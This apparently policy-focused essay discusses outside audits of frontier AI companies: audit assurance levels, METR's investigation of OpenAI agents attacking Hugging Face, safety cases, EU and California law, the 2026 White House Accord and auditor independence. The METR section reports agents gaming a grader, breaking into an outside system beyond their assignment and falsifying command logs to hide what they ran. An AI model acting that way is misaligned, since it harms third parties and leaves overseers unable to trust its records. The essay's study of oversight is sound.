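*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current proposal for outside audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

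They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that carried out most of the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so an auditor who tested only OpenAI's products would not have seen it.

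Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at either of the top two levels, so even a sincere company can't prove that it isn't deceiving its auditors.

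### What an outside body can check

A company's claims about safety concern several different things, and each needs its own kind of access.

| What to check | Access needed | What the company can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | The model, with and without safeguards, and its written reasoning | A different version in use; abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Internal processes | Records of launch decisions and private interviews with staff | Decisions made in conversation; objections that staff fear to repeat |
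| Incident records | Raw logs that the investigator selects, and people who can explain them | Events that nobody logged, or that fall outside the agreed dates |
| Safety staffing | Payroll, organization charts and interviews | Product work under a safety title; transfers after the visit |
| Computing power | Logs of which chips ran which jobs | Misleading job labels; chips assigned to a team but left idle |

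Testing a model's behavior requires the least cooperation from the company, since anyone with an account can test a released product. But most of the disputed signals concern the company itself, and outsiders can do little to check those without its consent. For example, a company may claim that its safety staff can delay a launch. An auditor could compare what the staff recommended before each of the last ten launches with what happened. If the staff asked for a delay four times and got it three times, that would be better evidence of their authority than an organization chart.

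Once a company has stated what it counts as safety work, checking the staff and computing power it devotes to that work is mostly bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues would go well beyond the AI Safety Index here, because they list the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors should see.

An audit can also go out of date quickly, because companies constantly change their models, safeguards and teams. A conclusion that was right in March may mislead readers by April. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring and fresh reviews after major releases or incidents.

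### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside body can currently learn and who sets the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

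OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used to communicate, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

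They found that the agents were working on a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to fool the automatic grader, found each other, and divided up the work. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, but the grader never ran the check they were trying to evade. Of the 533 agents active on the board shortly before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although agents recognized that it was outside their assignment.

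About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, because agents had learned to run one command while making it look as if they had run another. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler cases. This matters for every future audit, because auditors usually worry that a company has altered its logs, and AI agents could make the logs wrong even if the company is honest.

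The investigators also had to check whether their record was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. If an auditor draws 100 items and finds every one, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent are missing. But she can only sample from the list someone gives her, and the agents had also used other channels, which METR believes carried a small minority of their communication.

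### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. One question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so the report is poor evidence about OpenAI's managers, though it is good evidence about its agents.

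The audit also covered a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. METR gives an official start date of June 26, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed came from July 7 or later. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and compromised the company's infrastructure after July 13. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing *The New York Times*, complained that the company had dictated the terms of the audit.

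OpenAI could also strike any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the investigators had not agreed to anything that would have stopped them from disclosing that OpenAI had removed more.

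The investigators could not run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model down after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either. There was so much data that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read it, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught errors in the agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, thought this method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together. Another pointed out in OpenAI's defense that it had twice let the investigators return for more.

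METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also disclosed that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor who refuses a fee can still depend on a company's goodwill to be invited again.

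Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI note, in an article that Common Dreams quotes, that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel people to produce documents and testify. Such a body could have asked about the safeguards without OpenAI's consent.

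Voluntary access has produced some results that mandatory access might not have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and much confidential information for the report, which documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Taking part was probably easier because none of the four companies had to admit such problems alone.

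### Government testers

Governments can also test models, and they have knowledge that private auditors lack, such as classified information about weapons. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before its release and reported the results in late 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests measured, among other things, how well the model could write software and develop AI.

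The institutes tested "a version of" o1, and a company can keep changing a model after testers finish. They depended on OpenAI's cooperation and had no power to stop the release. A clean result therefore shows that testers found no danger in the version and time they had, and that the company was willing to let them look.

A government institute doesn't need the company's money, and it can publish awkward findings. The British one, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported one of the incidents in which a Claude model got into a real system. But governments have their own interests, since they buy AI, want their national companies to succeed and sometimes quarrel with them. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might hesitate to show American officials its worst test results. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors who are free of political as well as commercial influence.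 They favor private auditors partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

### Safety cases

An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and a safety case provides one. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear plants and railways also use them.

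The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: the model is unable to do the harm, outside controls would prevent it, the model can be trusted not to try, or other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it is becoming harder to make as models improve. Anthropic stopped relying on this argument for biology when its models did too well on quick tests.

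A safety case is useful to outsiders mainly because, if it is wrong, they can identify where. Unlike a general statement such as "We take biological risk seriously," a claim that filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, with the tests included, allows an auditor to check both the number and whether the tests resembled real attacks. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before its largest training runs continue, which would also create a record of what managers believed when they approved a run.

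Long arguments can give false confidence, though. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to hold, all five hold only about 77 percent of the time. The writers may also start from the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a launch date has the same temptation, so someone outside the team that wants to launch should try to refute the case.

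### What European and Californian law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without a company's consent. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

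A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in other ways that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models and, in most cases, have independent evaluators test the model.

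Under the code, a company's top management must also oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. This comes close to the disclosures that outsiders lack, but the details go to officials, not the public. The code sets no minimum, so one company could call five people appropriate and another two hundred, though the Commission can ask each of them why.

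The AI Act may have a gap because it generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. If an unreleased prototype attacks someone, the company could argue that the Act does not cover the prototype, even if the company has to explain the risks of every model it sells.

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it uses outside evaluators and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much third parties were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of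 the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, a safety team of any size or a figure for safety spending. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. An attack in which nobody is hurt, like the one on Hugging Face, would probably qualify only if the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

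Both laws change what a company's statements are worth, because a false one can now bring a penalty. The size of the penalty differs enormously. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly trouble a company that could save $300 million by breaking its framework. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. That would outweigh the $300 million if the company put the chance of receiving such a fine above 20 percent. (Being caught in a lie by California's attorney general might still cost a company far more in lost customers than the fine.)

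### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks for four layers of protection:

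1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

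The design resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. It creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law.

In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls, and that by January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards in place, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor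 model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

### When every company has a safety team

The accord makes a safety team expected rather than voluntary. Once all six companies have one, it no longer distinguishes them (a pooling outcome). xAI, now part of SpaceX, apparently had almost no safety staff in March. If it forms a team of five by the end of the year, it will have met this part of the accord as fully as OpenAI, which has far more safety staff.

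A committed company can still set itself apart, but it has to spend more. Suppose the required team costs 50 a year and, as in the worked example, a committed company values safety work at half its cost while an uncommitted one doesn't value it at all. To gain the reward of 150, the uncommitted company would spend up to 150 on top of the required 50. The committed company therefore has to spend more than 200 to stand out, whereas anything above 150 would be enough without the requirement. The spending is still worthwhile for the committed company, because an extra 150 of safety work costs it a net 75, which is less than the reward.

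Outsiders should also look beyond spending. Both of the invented companies below would comply with the accord.

| | Company that does the minimum | Company that does more |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Five people transferred from product work | 150 people, including specialists hired for the purpose |
| Head of the team | Reports to the executive in charge of launches | Reports to the board committee, which alone can dismiss her |
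| Authority | Writes a memo before each launch | Can stop a launch unless the chief executive overrules her in writing |
| Auditor's scope | The company chooses it | The auditor chooses it and can widen it |
| Publication | A statement that the controls are adequate | The findings, with an explanation of anything removed |

The arrangements in the right-hand column burden a company mainly by taking decisions away from its managers. That burden would be much greater for a company that expects to overrule its safety staff often than for one that expects to do so rarely, so these arrangements can distinguish the two even if their payrolls are equal.

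Missing the December deadline would also be revealing, because the accord requires so little that a signatory couldn't blame a lack of money. Teams that companies built before September 2026 are still evidence about the people who built them, because the accord did not exist then.

Losing the signal may be worthwhile. Outsiders want to tell careful companies from careless ones largely so that they can push the careless ones to improve. If the accord gets a company such as xAI to employ competent people to monitor its models, it will have achieved some of that improvement directly. The danger is that legislators and customers will treat having a safety team as proof of care when it is no longer evidence of care.

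### Standards written by the companies

Auditors need a standard to audit against, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three signatories also plan a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

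AI companies know the technology better than anyone, and they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Common standards would also let outsiders compare audits. Each company has some reason to want its rivals to follow them, because an accident at one company brings regulation and suspicion to all of them.

But companies that write a standard can write one they already meet. If all three pass on the first day, outsiders will learn nothing about how they differ. The companies could also make compliance so elaborate that smaller competitors struggle with it. The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its operators founded their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and took its inspections seriously. However, they were also overseen by a strong regulator that could shut a plant, and the new AI body would have no such American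 regulator to support it unless Congress created one. The body may also arrive late, as the signatories are supposed to have their own minimum standards by January 31.

### Who pays the auditor

Desai (2026) correctly complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, though her firm sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements. She describes a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favorable report. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

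In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and the auditor approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry.

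A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, the state instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, but AI companies could instead pay into a common fund like this one.

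Secrecy is a harder problem because a company has good reason to fear that visitors will leak details of a model or its defenses, and some findings would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. They also suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a shortened version to the public. Desai wants even the shortened reports to state what the auditors left out of their review. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company passed a hard examination or an easy one.

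Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for everyone else. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a fifth of the budget at a startup that spends $100 million a year. Desai warns that smaller firms could be shut out and argues that expectations should match the risks. California already uses a revenue threshold to do this, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

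AI could make audits cheaper, as it did for METR, whose three investigators could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts by themselves in six days. But OpenAI gave them the $400,000 worth of AI they used for free. Without this, an auditor would have had to raise the money or read much less.
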